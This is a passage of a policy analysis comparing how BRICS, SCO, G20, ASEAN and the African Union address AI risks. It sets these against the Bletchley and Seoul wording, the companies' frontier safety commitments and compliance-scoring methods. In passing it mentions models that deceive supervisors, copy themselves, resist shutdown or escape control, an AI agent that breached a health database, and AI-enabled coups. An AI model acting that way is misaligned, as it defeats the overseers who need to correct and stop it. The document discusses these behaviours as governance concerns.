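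The African Union's Executive Council seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails, so a single member cannot block a text. This makes agreement much easier, since by the crude calculation used earlier, all 55 members would accept a given sentence only 6 per cent of the time. However, majority voting gives the African Union no more authority over a company in California or Beijing.

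Governments in this position depend on what developers choose to tell them, even in a rich and technically capable country like Singapore. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database in 2026, Singapore's national security minister, K Shanmugam, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon and asked for immediate transparency and early warning of incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," he said. The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has objected to that dependence, saying that technology corporations must not dictate how AI is governed.

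Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, argue that a hotline between Washington and Beijing will help them manage their own crises but will not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects. This is reasonable, since neither power would necessarily pass on a warning to Jakarta. But a regional system would still need information from AI companies, which ASEAN cannot compel them to provide. ASEAN could make disclosure a condition of access to its markets, but its members would have to act together.

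ASEAN and the African Union have not gone further on the main rival initiatives. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that ASEAN has no common position on WAICO or on Pax Silica, the American programme. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the WAICO treaty. At the November 2026 summit in Manila, Malaysia called for closer work with China on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

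At the same summit, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a package with ASEAN that includes developing AI safety standards, though he gave little detail on funding. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans a law in early 2027 requiring companies to allow independent evaluations of their models. If the law passes and the companies or Australia share the results, ASEAN regulators could use evidence they have no power to demand themselves.

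In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister told the UN that countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore is next in line to chair ASEAN and has more experience of joint testing than any other member, so it could give the safety network a first project. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that the country's announced priorities are cross-border data flows and help for smaller firms, though it also wants to align members' approaches to AI governance.

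## Do any of these texts address dangerous capabilities?

BRICS and SCO leaders have addressed dangerous capabilities only in general terms. At Rio, BRICS leaders asked for AI systems that help prevent computer attacks. At Bishkek in September 2026, SCO leaders said that nobody should misuse AI to harm human life. Neither group told developers what to do about a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Several of the same governments have accepted much more explicit wording at AI summits outside these groupings.

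### The main texts compared

A dash in the table means that a text's main provisions on AI do not address the subject. WAICO's row is based on official summaries of its founding agreement. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

| Text | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of human control | AGI | Military use | Open-weight release |
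|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 principles, 2019 | — | "Misuse" in general | Safeguards that keep a role for human decisions | — | — | — |
| G20 leaders, 2023 and 2024 | — | — | "Appropriate human oversight" | — | — | — |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | — | Standards for secure AI | — | — | Separate work by the Peace and Security Council | — |
| ASEAN guides, 2024 and 2025 | — | Malicious use, mainly fraud | Research on alignment | — | 2024 guide leaves out purely military systems | — |
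| BRICS, Rio, 2025 | — | Design systems to prevent "computer attacks" | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" | A "prudent approach" | Outside the guidelines | Encouraged, with no test first |
| SCO, Tianjin, 2025 | — | Separate passages on cybersecurity | More "controllability" | — | — | — |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| SCO, Bishkek, 2026 | Separate paragraphs that do not mention AI | Separate paragraphs that do not mention AI | — | — | No misuse of AI against a state's security or territory | — |
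| G20 ministers, 2026 | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| BRICS, New Delhi, 2026 | — | "Secure" AI in general | — | — | — | — |

Human oversight is the most common safeguard in the table, but it usually concerns everyday decisions, such as the loan refusals mentioned earlier. People could review every one of those decisions while using a model that its developer could not shut down. The OECD came closer to addressing shutdown in May 2024, when it revised its principles to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. G20 leaders reaffirmed the 2019 version, which lacks this addition, at Johannesburg the following year.

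"Controllability" in the Tianjin Declaration is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model obeys its operators, but in Chinese technology policy "secure and controllable" often describes equipment that a foreign supplier cannot switch off or use for spying. A government could promote the second kind of control without testing how any model behaves.

BRICS leaders kept some safety wording at New Delhi, although People's Daily's abridged version omits it. Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that they called for international cooperation to keep AI "safe, secure, inclusive and reliable". These are desirable qualities rather than hazards. The leaders were more direct about nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's Chinese text, they express concern about growing nuclear danger and the risk of nuclear conflict, and insist that safeguards on nuclear material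 must hold even in wartime.

### Misuse and human oversight in the Rio statement

The sentence closest to a duty for developers is in the Rio statement's paragraph on safety and trust. BRICS leaders wrote that designers should build AI systems to allow "effective detection and prevention of misuse", such as fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. These are real hazards, and developers could act on the request.

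A company that runs a model on its own computers could comply by training the model to refuse requests to break into a network, watching for customers who keep trying, closing their accounts and warning the likely victims. A regulator could then ask how many such attempts the company had caught.

Most of this is impossible with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot see what users ask of their own copies. Developers can still reduce the danger before release, for example by leaving some material out of the training data. In the same statement, the leaders encouraged open-source development but did not explain how a developer should detect misuse of a model it no longer controls.

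The leaders promised a "harmonious human-machine relationship" in which people keep ultimate authority. They said they would prioritise human supervision, transparency in AI decision-making and ways of holding people accountable. A legislature could build on the promise of ultimate authority by requiring developers to prove that they can stop a model during a long task. The promise does not mention models that copy themselves, deceive their supervisors or resist shutdown.

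The leaders were specific about some dangers that concerned them. In a paragraph headed "Stick to the Facts", they warned that realistic fake text, images, audio and video could manipulate public opinion, incite unrest and weaken trust in institutions. Their proposed responses included tools that quickly flag false content, lessons in judging it, and clear ethical guidelines and regulations. Elsewhere they worried that people who rely too heavily on AI might lose some of their ability to think and decide. BRICS drafters can evidently agree on how to describe a hazard, so a general inability to write about harm doesn't explain why they omitted biological weapons.

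### The AGI passage, line by line

The heading of the paragraph on AGI calls for a "prudent approach", which suggests caution about the technology itself, but the paragraph's two sentences are mostly about who will benefit.

In the first sentence, the leaders say that AGI research should be ethical and that deployment should be responsible and "in a trusted manner". Their stated purpose is to speed up economic growth, especially in emerging and developing economies, and to tackle pressing social problems. In the second sentence, they give their only warning, which is that AGI could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence if it ends up "concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

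The six questions from the earlier test give these results:

1. *Hazard.* The heading and the first sentence name none. The second names inequality and dependence, which are serious problems but not dangerous capabilities.
2. *Threshold.* The leaders do not define AGI, so two honest readers could disagree about whether a model already on sale qualifies. They also do not say how many actors count as "a few".
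3. *Duty.* The first sentence asks for ethical research and responsible deployment. It describes no action that would distinguish a responsible developer from an irresponsible one. The second sentence asks for nothing.
4. *Bearer.* No line assigns the work to companies, governments or anyone else.
5. *Verification.* There is none.
6. *Consequence.* The second sentence describes what might follow from concentration, but no line attaches a consequence to breaking the guidelines.

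The passage therefore meets one of the six criteria, and only for an economic hazard. It is still useful that eleven governments took AGI seriously enough to mention it, and a member could cite the word "prudent" in a later negotiation over testing.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, expressed the same concern about concentration more bluntly, telling the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. His remark is about powerful people using AI against others. Distributing ownership more fairly would not solve the separate problem of a model that escapes everyone's control.

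The leaders were also vague about concentration, although it was their own priority. They could have asked each member with a frontier developer, in practice only China, to guarantee access for researchers in the other ten members and to report each year how many had received it.

### From qualities to harms in the SCO

SCO leaders adopted a statement on AI at Tianjin in 2025, separate from their general declaration. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives an English version, which lists the leaders of all ten members except India. The nine supported shared infrastructure, training and investment, and agreed to develop "safe and responsible AI". They also promised to keep "a balance between development and security" in international regulation, without explaining what a good balance would require.

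The nine also proposed a dialogue mechanism to coordinate governance rules and technical standards. Officials could use it to discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities. Most of the other measures in the statement are voluntary or concern the spread of AI.

At Bishkek a year later, the leaders moved from desirable qualities to harms. In Xinhua's Chinese text, they reject the misuse of AI to deliberately endanger human life and health, or to damage any state's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. The part about life and health would cover a biological attack planned with a chatbot. But "deliberately" excludes accidents, and probably also harm that a model causes without any human intending it.

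The sentence appears in the security part of the declaration, close to paragraphs on cyberattacks and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the leaders do not connect these subjects. For example, they propose to explore an international biosecurity body but do not suggest that it look at AI. An earlier statement by their foreign ministers in July, published by the SCO (2026), covers weapons of mass destruction, biological security and information security but does not mention AI.

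The SCO has more formal arrangements for dealing with cyberattacks than for any other hazard. It treats them as part of *information security*, which in SCO texts also covers what people publish online. Digital Watch's *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high on the agenda* (2025) reports that the Tianjin leaders promoted both cybersecurity norms and cyber sovereignty. CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026) reports that leaders at Bishkek approved rules for a security centre that will include an information security branch, approved a plan for 2026–2028, and signed a memorandum on AI cooperation.

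The new branch could collect reports of attacks by AI agents and warn members about them, which would be useful even if SCO leaders never agreed on rules for developers. But because the definition of information security is broad, a member could also use the reporting channel to pursue critics who publish from another member's territory.

### What the same governments accepted at Bletchley and Seoul

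Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories include the United States and six of today's BRICS members (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates).

The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They distinguished deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

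The declaration names hazards and says who should deal with them, but it sets no numerical threshold and provides for no inspectors or penalties. It also supports developing countries that want to build AI skills and close the development gap. Governments therefore covered catastrophe and development in one short document, and China and Brazil accepted both parts.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further at Seoul in May 2024, giving two examples of what a severe risk might look like. One was a model that could "meaningfully assist" people outside governments in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that could evade human oversight through deception or "autonomous replication", which means copying itself without permission. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, so four of the governments represented at Rio had approved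 explicit wording on biological weapons fourteen months before that meeting. China did not sign the ministers' text.

The Seoul ministers also said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, while China, India and Brazil accepted it. By then the hosts had changed the event's name from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit.

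India held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, and it brought the Americans and British back. Bhavsar (2026) reports in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that 88 countries adopted the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, including the United States, China and Britain, along with the EU. A later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 countries and international organisations.

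The declaration gained this wide support by being less precise. One of its seven pillars is secure and trusted AI, and the others include wider access to AI resources, science, economic growth and skills. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative AI development* (2026) describes the declaration's contents as voluntary principles. Vikaspedia adds that the signatories emphasised respect for national sovereignty. The declaration contains no concrete commitment on dangerous capabilities, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to change how it supervises its companies.

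### The companies' promises as a yardstick

Companies made more specific commitments at Seoul than any government did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Five of the twenty are based in BRICS countries: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

Each company agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before training, during training and before deployment. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep the risk below them, and publish this framework before the Paris summit. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds.

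| Question | Rio: AGI passage | Rio: misuse sentence | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul: ministers | Seoul: companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard | Inequality and dependence | Computer attacks and fraud | Cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight | "Severe risks", which each company specifies |
| 2. Threshold | No | No | Partly: the most advanced models | Partly: "meaningfully assist" | Each company sets its own |
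| 3. Duty | Too vague to act on | Design against misuse | Test for safety | Work on thresholds | Assess, reduce the risk and, if necessary, stop |
| 4. Bearer | No | Developers, by implication | Frontier developers | Governments | The companies that signed |
| 5. Verification | No | No | No | No | Partly: publication and some outside evaluation |
| 6. Consequence | No | No | No | No | No penalty for breaking the promise |

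The main weakness of the companies' version is that each firm writes its own rule. A developer can set a threshold so high that no model will reach it, or raise the threshold when a model comes close.

Many companies published frameworks, though some were late. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. All twelve had signed at Seoul or joined later. G42, an Emirati company, was the only one based in a BRICS country. Its framework sets thresholds for help with biological threats and for offensive cyber operations, which is more specific than anything BRICS leaders have published.

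It was easier to get companies to publish safety frameworks than to get them to act consistently. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was honouring the commitments. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is commercially understandable, but it makes OpenAI's promise depend partly on its least careful competitor.

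The commitments still gave outsiders grounds for specific complaints, and the parliamentarians could cite a date, a model and a missing document. Nobody could complain as specifically that a company had failed to take a "prudent approach" to AGI. California's legislature also turned a similar promise into law in September 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

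### Why the groupings say less

Different priorities explain much of what these texts cover. The Rio statement is most detailed on the problems that BRICS members talk about most, such as access, jobs, copyright and false information. A Fudan University report on BRICS and AI describes "a development-first path" taking shape at India's AI summit. A government whose hospitals lack reliable electricity may reasonably put computing power ahead of rules for models that only a few foreign companies can build.

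But priorities depend on the occasion as well as the country. Brazil, China, India and Indonesia accepted warnings of catastrophe at Bletchley, where Britain chose the subject, but focused on other subjects when they held the chair. The United States also changed, from supporting the Bletchley text to opposing new institutions for governing AI. Most governments wrote less about extreme risk in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, whatever group they were meeting in, so the Rio declaration should be compared with the texts from Paris and New Delhi as well as the one from Bletchley.

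The consensus rule is a weaker explanation for the missing hazards. By the crude calculation used earlier, all eleven BRICS members would accept a given sentence 57 per cent of the time, and all 29 parties at Bletchley only 23 per cent of the time, yet the Bletchley parties agreed on much stronger wording. However, Britain chose whom to invite, and neither Russia nor Iran attended. Either might have objected to the same wording at Rio, but both later accepted the Bishkek sentence on harm to human life, so they do not refuse all wording of this kind. It is also possible that nobody at Rio proposed a sentence on biological weapons.

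The need for consensus better explains the missing duties. Even on access to technology, where BRICS leaders agreed about the problem, they set no deadlines, named no responsible bodies and included no checks. Each member had some reason to avoid obligations that might bind it, and under consensus one reluctant member can block them. If leaders had been more interested in frontier safety, the Rio statement would probably have included a paragraph on biological weapons, but not necessarily inspections.

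The Rio guidelines exclude military matters, which may have led drafters to avoid anything involving weapons. They did not have to, because a terrorist who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen is a civilian using a civilian product. The European Union's AI Act also excludes military systems, yet it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The SCO's leaders discussed AI as a security matter but did not link it to biological weapons. One likely cause is that governments divide the work, with disarmament officials drafting one paragraph and digital ministries another.

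Some governments may doubt the risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue this position carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt and keep control. They also think attempts to restrict powerful models would concentrate them in fewer hands, and they prefer to strengthen society's defences. An official from a country that has long faced restrictions on technology might find this persuasive, especially when the companies that warn about AI also sell it.

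Doubt about these hazards does not explain every member's position, however. China's national framework on AI safety covers both loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, and India and three other members approved the Seoul wording. A member that wanted to raise such a hazard at the next BRICS summit would therefore not have to persuade every government from the beginning. It could propose the sentence those four have already accepted and ask the remaining seven what they would change.

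### Are access and inequality safety questions?

BRICS leaders' concern about concentration also appears in research on extreme risks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. Leaders who could replace them with obedient AI systems would no longer face that restraint. On this view, "a few actors" with AGI would threaten safety as well as equality.

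Access can also help countries protect themselves. If attackers use a model to find flaws in hospital software, a hospital in Addis Ababa needs a similar model, or help from someone who has one, to find and fix the flaws first. Regulators need access to test safeguards in local languages, which can be weaker than those in English. A state that depends entirely on one supplier may also find it hard to reject an unsafe product.

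Governments that expect no benefit from AI have little reason to accept restrictions on it, and may suspect that safety rules are meant to keep them behind. Offering them models, training or computing power could make such rules more politically acceptable. BRICS foreign ministers came close to this idea in May 2026, when they asked for wider access to AI while ensuring its safety.

These arguments work better for some hazards than for others. Suppose that one user in ten million would try to build a biological weapon if a model could help. A model with a billion users would then have a hundred such people among them. Wider access to such a model makes an attack more likely unless the safeguards also improve. The same is true of loss of control. Giving eleven countries copies of a model that resists shutdown does not make it safer, and more developers racing to build such models could mean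 less time for testing each one.

Sharing AI between countries also does little to limit the concentration of power within them. A president who wanted to replace disobedient officials with AI would benefit from easier access to it. The Rio statement's strong defence of digital sovereignty would make it harder for other members to object.

The danger therefore depends largely on what governments and developers share. A developer can offer a powerful model over the internet, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Governments can share test results, repaired software and smaller models with little danger. Publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous biological capability is much riskier, because nobody can reverse it. BRICS leaders could ask for the first two kinds of sharing immediately and make the publication of weights depend on a test beforehand.

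## Do members carry out what they promise?

G20 and BRICS governments take at least some action on most of the promises that researchers check. The latest average scores are 70 per cent for the G20 and 83 per cent for BRICS, and each grouping has scored 100 per cent on a promise about AI. Those perfect scores are weak evidence about safety, because the governments had mainly promised to keep talking.

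### How researchers score a promise

Two research groups do most of this work, one at the University of Toronto and the other at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration (RANEPA) in Moscow. They worked together for years but have published separately since the 2023 summits, a change RANEPA attributes to "legal uncertainties". Both still use a method that the Toronto group developed for the G7 in 1996.

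Analysts first identify the commitments in a leaders' declaration. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) defines a commitment as a specific, public and collective promise of future action towards an identified target. Analysts found 174 in the G20's Rio declaration of November 2024. They then chose a few to check, favouring those that were important to the summit, measurable and possible for a government to carry out at least partly within a year.

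For each chosen commitment, analysts write down what counts as compliance and search official documents and news reports for evidence. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The analysts average the members' scores and convert the result:

percentage = (average + 1) / 2 × 100

At Rome in 2021, G20 leaders promised to put their AI principles into practice. In *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022) gave ten members a compliance score of +1, nine members 0 and South Africa −1. The average is 0.45, which they report as 73 per cent on a scale where −1 is 0 per cent and +1 is 100 per cent.

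Only half of the members fully kept this promise, but the score was 73 per cent because members also receive credit for partial compliance. Fourteen full scores, one partial score and five failures would have produced the same percentage. If every member had started work and none had finished, the score would have been 50 per cent.

### The latest results

The G20's 70 per cent figure is based on 13 of the 174 Rio commitments. It is close to the 71 per cent average that *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) calculates from 447 assessments since 2008. *RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report* (Ignatov, Popova and colleagues, 2025) checked 8 of the 250 commitments from the October 2024 BRICS summit. Five countries appear in both reports.

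| Member | G20 score (13 commitments) | BRICS score (8 commitments) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 92% | 88% |
| China | 77% | 94% |
| India | 69% | 81% |
| Russia | 42% | 94% |
| South Africa | 69% | 88% |
| Average of the five | 70% | 89% |

These governments may take BRICS promises more seriously, but the promises may also have been easier to keep or the assessors more generous. Russia's scores differ the most. The Moscow academy placed Russia joint first after a summit it had hosted, while Toronto placed it joint second from bottom. Hosts may have an advantage in both reports, since analysts choose commitments partly to reflect the host's priorities. Brazil, which hosted the G20 in 2024, shared first place with the European Union.

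The United States came last in the G20, with a score of 27 per cent. It fully kept two promises, on energy supply chains and fertiliser, partly kept three and failed on eight. Joe Biden's administration had agreed to the declaration two months before Donald Trump took office. Trump was president for most of the period the analysts checked (Kirton 2025, *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*). An election can therefore end a country's support for a summit promise almost immediately.

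America's failures hardly affected the G20's average, which would have been 72 per cent without the United States. The average counts every member equally, which is reasonable for many subjects but misleading for frontier AI. If all 21 members promised to have the most capable models tested before release, and only the United States and China broke the promise, the score would be 90 per cent, although almost every frontier developer would have escaped the tests.

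### The scores on AI

Each percentage below concerns a single commitment.

| Summit | Promise | Members assessed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, Rome 2021 | Put the AI principles into practice, with small firms in mind | 20 | 73% |
| G20, New Delhi 2023 | Cooperate on AI and continue discussing its governance | 20 | 100% |
| G20, Rio 2024 | Work with digital platforms on transparency | 21 | 79% |
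| BRICS, Kazan 2024 | Encourage exchanges and dialogue on AI | 9 | 100% |

The G20's AI scores rose from 73 to 100 per cent as the test became much easier. In 2021, a full score required "strong action" in five fields: research, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. Governments had to go beyond declarations and discussions, for example by spending money or changing laws, and some of their action had to help small firms.

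Governments could get a full compliance score on the G20's 2023 promise by cooperating and discussing governance. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, counted support for existing efforts, and even verbal affirmation, towards compliance. Their evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on AI and web accessibility, and a UN General Assembly resolution that every country had accepted by consensus.

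Even the stricter test did not measure safety. Its five fields came from the recommendations to governments that accompanied the AI principles. A government could score +1 by funding research and training without checking whether any developer had followed the safety principle by managing the risks of its models.

The BRICS score has a different problem, because the assessors do not seem to have followed their own rule. Full compliance required dialogue within BRICS, the use of AI for development, and action on at least one of four risks: malicious use, misinformation, privacy leaks and discrimination. The definition of malicious use was broad enough to include an AI-assisted biological attack, so the assessment could have covered dangerous capabilities.

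Ignatov and colleagues cite the same March 2025 meeting on industrial cooperation for all nine members. For six of them (Russia, India, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, Iran and Ethiopia), the evidence includes no action that clearly addresses any of the four risks. The other evidence for Russia is school courses and grants for AI research centres, and the evidence for South Africa includes its tax agency's plans to use AI. Scoring these six members 0 would reduce the result from 100 to 67 per cent. Ethiopia's entry begins with a score of 0 but ends with +1, and the assessors used the higher figure.

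The G20 has averaged 75 per cent compliance with 19 digital commitments, according to Kirton. The G7 has averaged 74 per cent with 22 commitments on digital technology and AI, according to *G7 France*, a publication on the Évian summit. On these figures, the G7, a group of rich democracies, keeps its digital promises no better than the G20 does, though the two groups promised different things.

### Selection and cause

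The analysts checked 7 per cent of the commitments from the G20's Rio summit and 3 per cent of those from the BRICS summit in Kazan. They did not choose these at random, so the average scores may not apply to the rest. The one-year criterion also favours quick tasks over slow ones, such as building a laboratory that can test frontier models. Wu and Kaur acknowledge that some policies take several years and that a score of −1 does not always mean a government was unwilling.

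Some of the chosen sentences are barely promises. In one of the eight from the Kazan summit, leaders "welcome the use of local currencies". In another, they acknowledge that reform of voting shares at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is urgent. The method's definition requires a commitment to identify a future action, and neither sentence does.

Most of the recent AI texts have no compliance scores yet. RANEPA published its report a month before the July 2025 BRICS summit in Rio, so it could not assess the commitments leaders adopted there, which number 126 by D'Auria's count. In late August 2026, the G20 Research Group's *G20 Analysis* page still listed no compliance report on the Johannesburg summit.

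Showing that a summit caused what a government did afterwards is harder still. Ignatov and colleagues credit Brazil with a Senate vote on an AI bill in December 2024, seven weeks after the Kazan summit. But legislators had introduced the bill in 2023, as its number (2338/2023) shows. Dawe and colleagues count Argentine technology grants dated 1 November 2021, the day after the Rome summit ended, though Argentina must have planned them earlier.

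A better test would compare what each government did with what it would have done without the promise. Researchers could compare members with similar countries outside the grouping, or look for laws and budgets that cite the summit. Either approach would take more work than collecting a year's announcements, but it could show whether a promise changed policy or only described existing policy.

### Why easy promises get high scores

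In a classic 1996 paper, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments choose which treaties to sign, so a government that accepts only what it already planned to do will have an excellent compliance record without ever changing its plans. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties with little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement was not very important.

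An agreement is *deep* if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deep agreements usually need stronger penalties because each state has more to gain by cheating while the others comply. High compliance without penalties may therefore mean that the members avoided deep agreements.

The G20's 2023 promise on AI fits this argument well. Its twenty perfect compliance scores are what one would expect if no government had to change what it was doing. Governments were already discussing AI at the UN and the OECD, and Britain had announced the Bletchley summit three months before G20 leaders met in New Delhi.

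A promise to test before release whether models can help with biological weapons would be much deeper. The American government would have to delay its companies while wondering whether China was delaying Moonshot and Alibaba, and China would face the same doubt. Each government would be tempted to let its companies skip the tests, so the promise would need verification, and compliance would probably be below 100 per cent. But if the promise led even half of the frontier developers to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, it would do more for safety than the New Delhi promise.

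The consensus rule also encourages weak promises. South Africa's Institute for Economic Justice identifies a trade-off between ambition and agreement in consensus-based bodies (*Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report*, 2026). Kirton rates 70 per cent of the 195 commitments at Johannesburg as weak, because leaders mostly promised to continue what they were already doing.

However, high compliance does not prove that a promise was shallow, because some useful arrangements give members little reason to cheat. For example, if governments agree to name contact points for AI incidents, each benefits from having its own calls answered.

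Kirton also reports that specific wording goes with higher compliance on health, and short deadlines with higher compliance on climate. This need not contradict Downs and his colleagues, because a promise can be precise without being deep. A promise to publish a report by June, for example, is precise and easy to keep. A grouping could therefore make its AI promises more precise without necessarily lowering its compliance score, but making them deeper would be harder.

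### Promises that changed behaviour

The G20's best record is in finance. In the review of the G20's first twenty years, South Africa's Presidency (2025) reported that members consider the group highly effective on financial policy, macroeconomic policy and tax. Members were judging their own work, but the laws that followed some promises are stronger evidence.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks traded many derivatives privately with each other. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When one bank got into trouble, regulators could not tell which others would lose money. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that standardised derivatives should go through central clearing houses by the end of 2012. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a contract and collects security from both, so one bank's failure is less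 likely to bring down others.

The European Union's 2012 law on these contracts cites the Pittsburgh promise, which is direct evidence that the summit influenced it. The evidence for American law is weaker, because the US Treasury had proposed central clearing four months before the summit. Both were late, as the United States began to require clearing in 2013 and the EU in 2016. An analyst scoring them at the end of 2012 would probably have given each a 0, for work in progress, even though they were changing a huge market.

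G20 leaders also threatened sanctions in April 2009 against tax havens that refused to share bank information. The havens had signed more than 300 information-sharing treaties by the end of the year. But *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that tax evaders mostly moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their home country. An AI rule that covered only some countries could similarly lead some developers to move to the others.

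In both cases, a crisis had made the harm obvious, and the governments with authority over the largest banks wanted action. The promises were specific enough for outsiders to see who was late. Between summits, the Financial Stability Board tracked progress on derivatives, and a forum linked to the OECD tracked progress on tax. Kirton's data only slightly support the value of such specialist bodies. Compliance averages 74 per cent on the six priority subjects that have a matching international organisation, compared with 71 per cent overall.

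The AI promises in the table had no deadline, and no specialist body published each member's progress. The BRICS Think Tanks Council has recommended stronger monitoring and better tracking of outcomes. BRICS members could start by reporting each year on how they have carried out the Rio AI statement, although the statement gives them few specific tasks to report on.

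## Have such groupings ever restrained a dangerous technology?

Small groups of mostly non-Western states have helped restrain nuclear weapons but not cyberattacks. The clearest success is between Brazil and Argentina, which have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. Regional treaties also keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia, though most of the states that joined had none to give up. SCO members helped put their ideas about cyberspace on the UN's agenda but accepted no checks on their own hackers.

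| | SCO cyber agreement, 2009 | Four nuclear-weapon-free zones, 1967–2006 | Brazilian-Argentine nuclear agency, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Six states, including Russia and China | About 90 states, few of them with advanced nuclear programmes | Two rivals that could both enrich uranium |
| What they gave up | Attacks on each other's information systems | Making, testing, acquiring or hosting nuclear weapons | The option of building a bomb, and secrecy about their plants |
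| Who checks | Nobody | International inspectors | Each other's inspectors, alongside international ones |
| What changed | The UN's agenda, but little visible conduct | No member has built a bomb since joining, though few had plans to | Each country can see what the other does with its nuclear material |

### The SCO's cyber agreement

Russia first asked the UN for rules on information security in 1998, but it made faster progress among its neighbours. In June 2009, six governments met in Yekaterinburg and signed the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, a binding treaty. Each government promises not to misuse or interfere with the others' information systems, and to help protect them.

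That is a definite duty, but the agreement doesn't assign anyone to check compliance. The governments hold consultations, normally every six months, and any of them may withhold information if sharing it could harm its national interests. They settle disputes by negotiation, and a member can leave with 90 days' notice. Under the six-part test used earlier, the agreement specifies hazards, a duty and who bears it, but it has no threshold, verification or consequence.

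Two of the six threats the governments list go well beyond hacking. One is information harmful to another state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", including anything that distorts the picture of its political system. A foreign newspaper's report on corruption could qualify. The other is the use of a "dominant position" in technology. The governments accuse some advanced states of deliberately hindering other countries' access to technology, and object to monopolies in software and hardware. BRICS leaders made a similar complaint about AI at Rio sixteen years later.

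### How the idea reached the UN

McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, describes the SCO as a place for a "soft launch", where member governments agree on principles among themselves before seeking wider support. In September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a voluntary code of conduct that drew on their 2009 agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *China, Russia and Other Countries Submit the Document* (2011) that they hoped to reach consensus on rules for how states behave. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined them in sending a revised version in January 2015.

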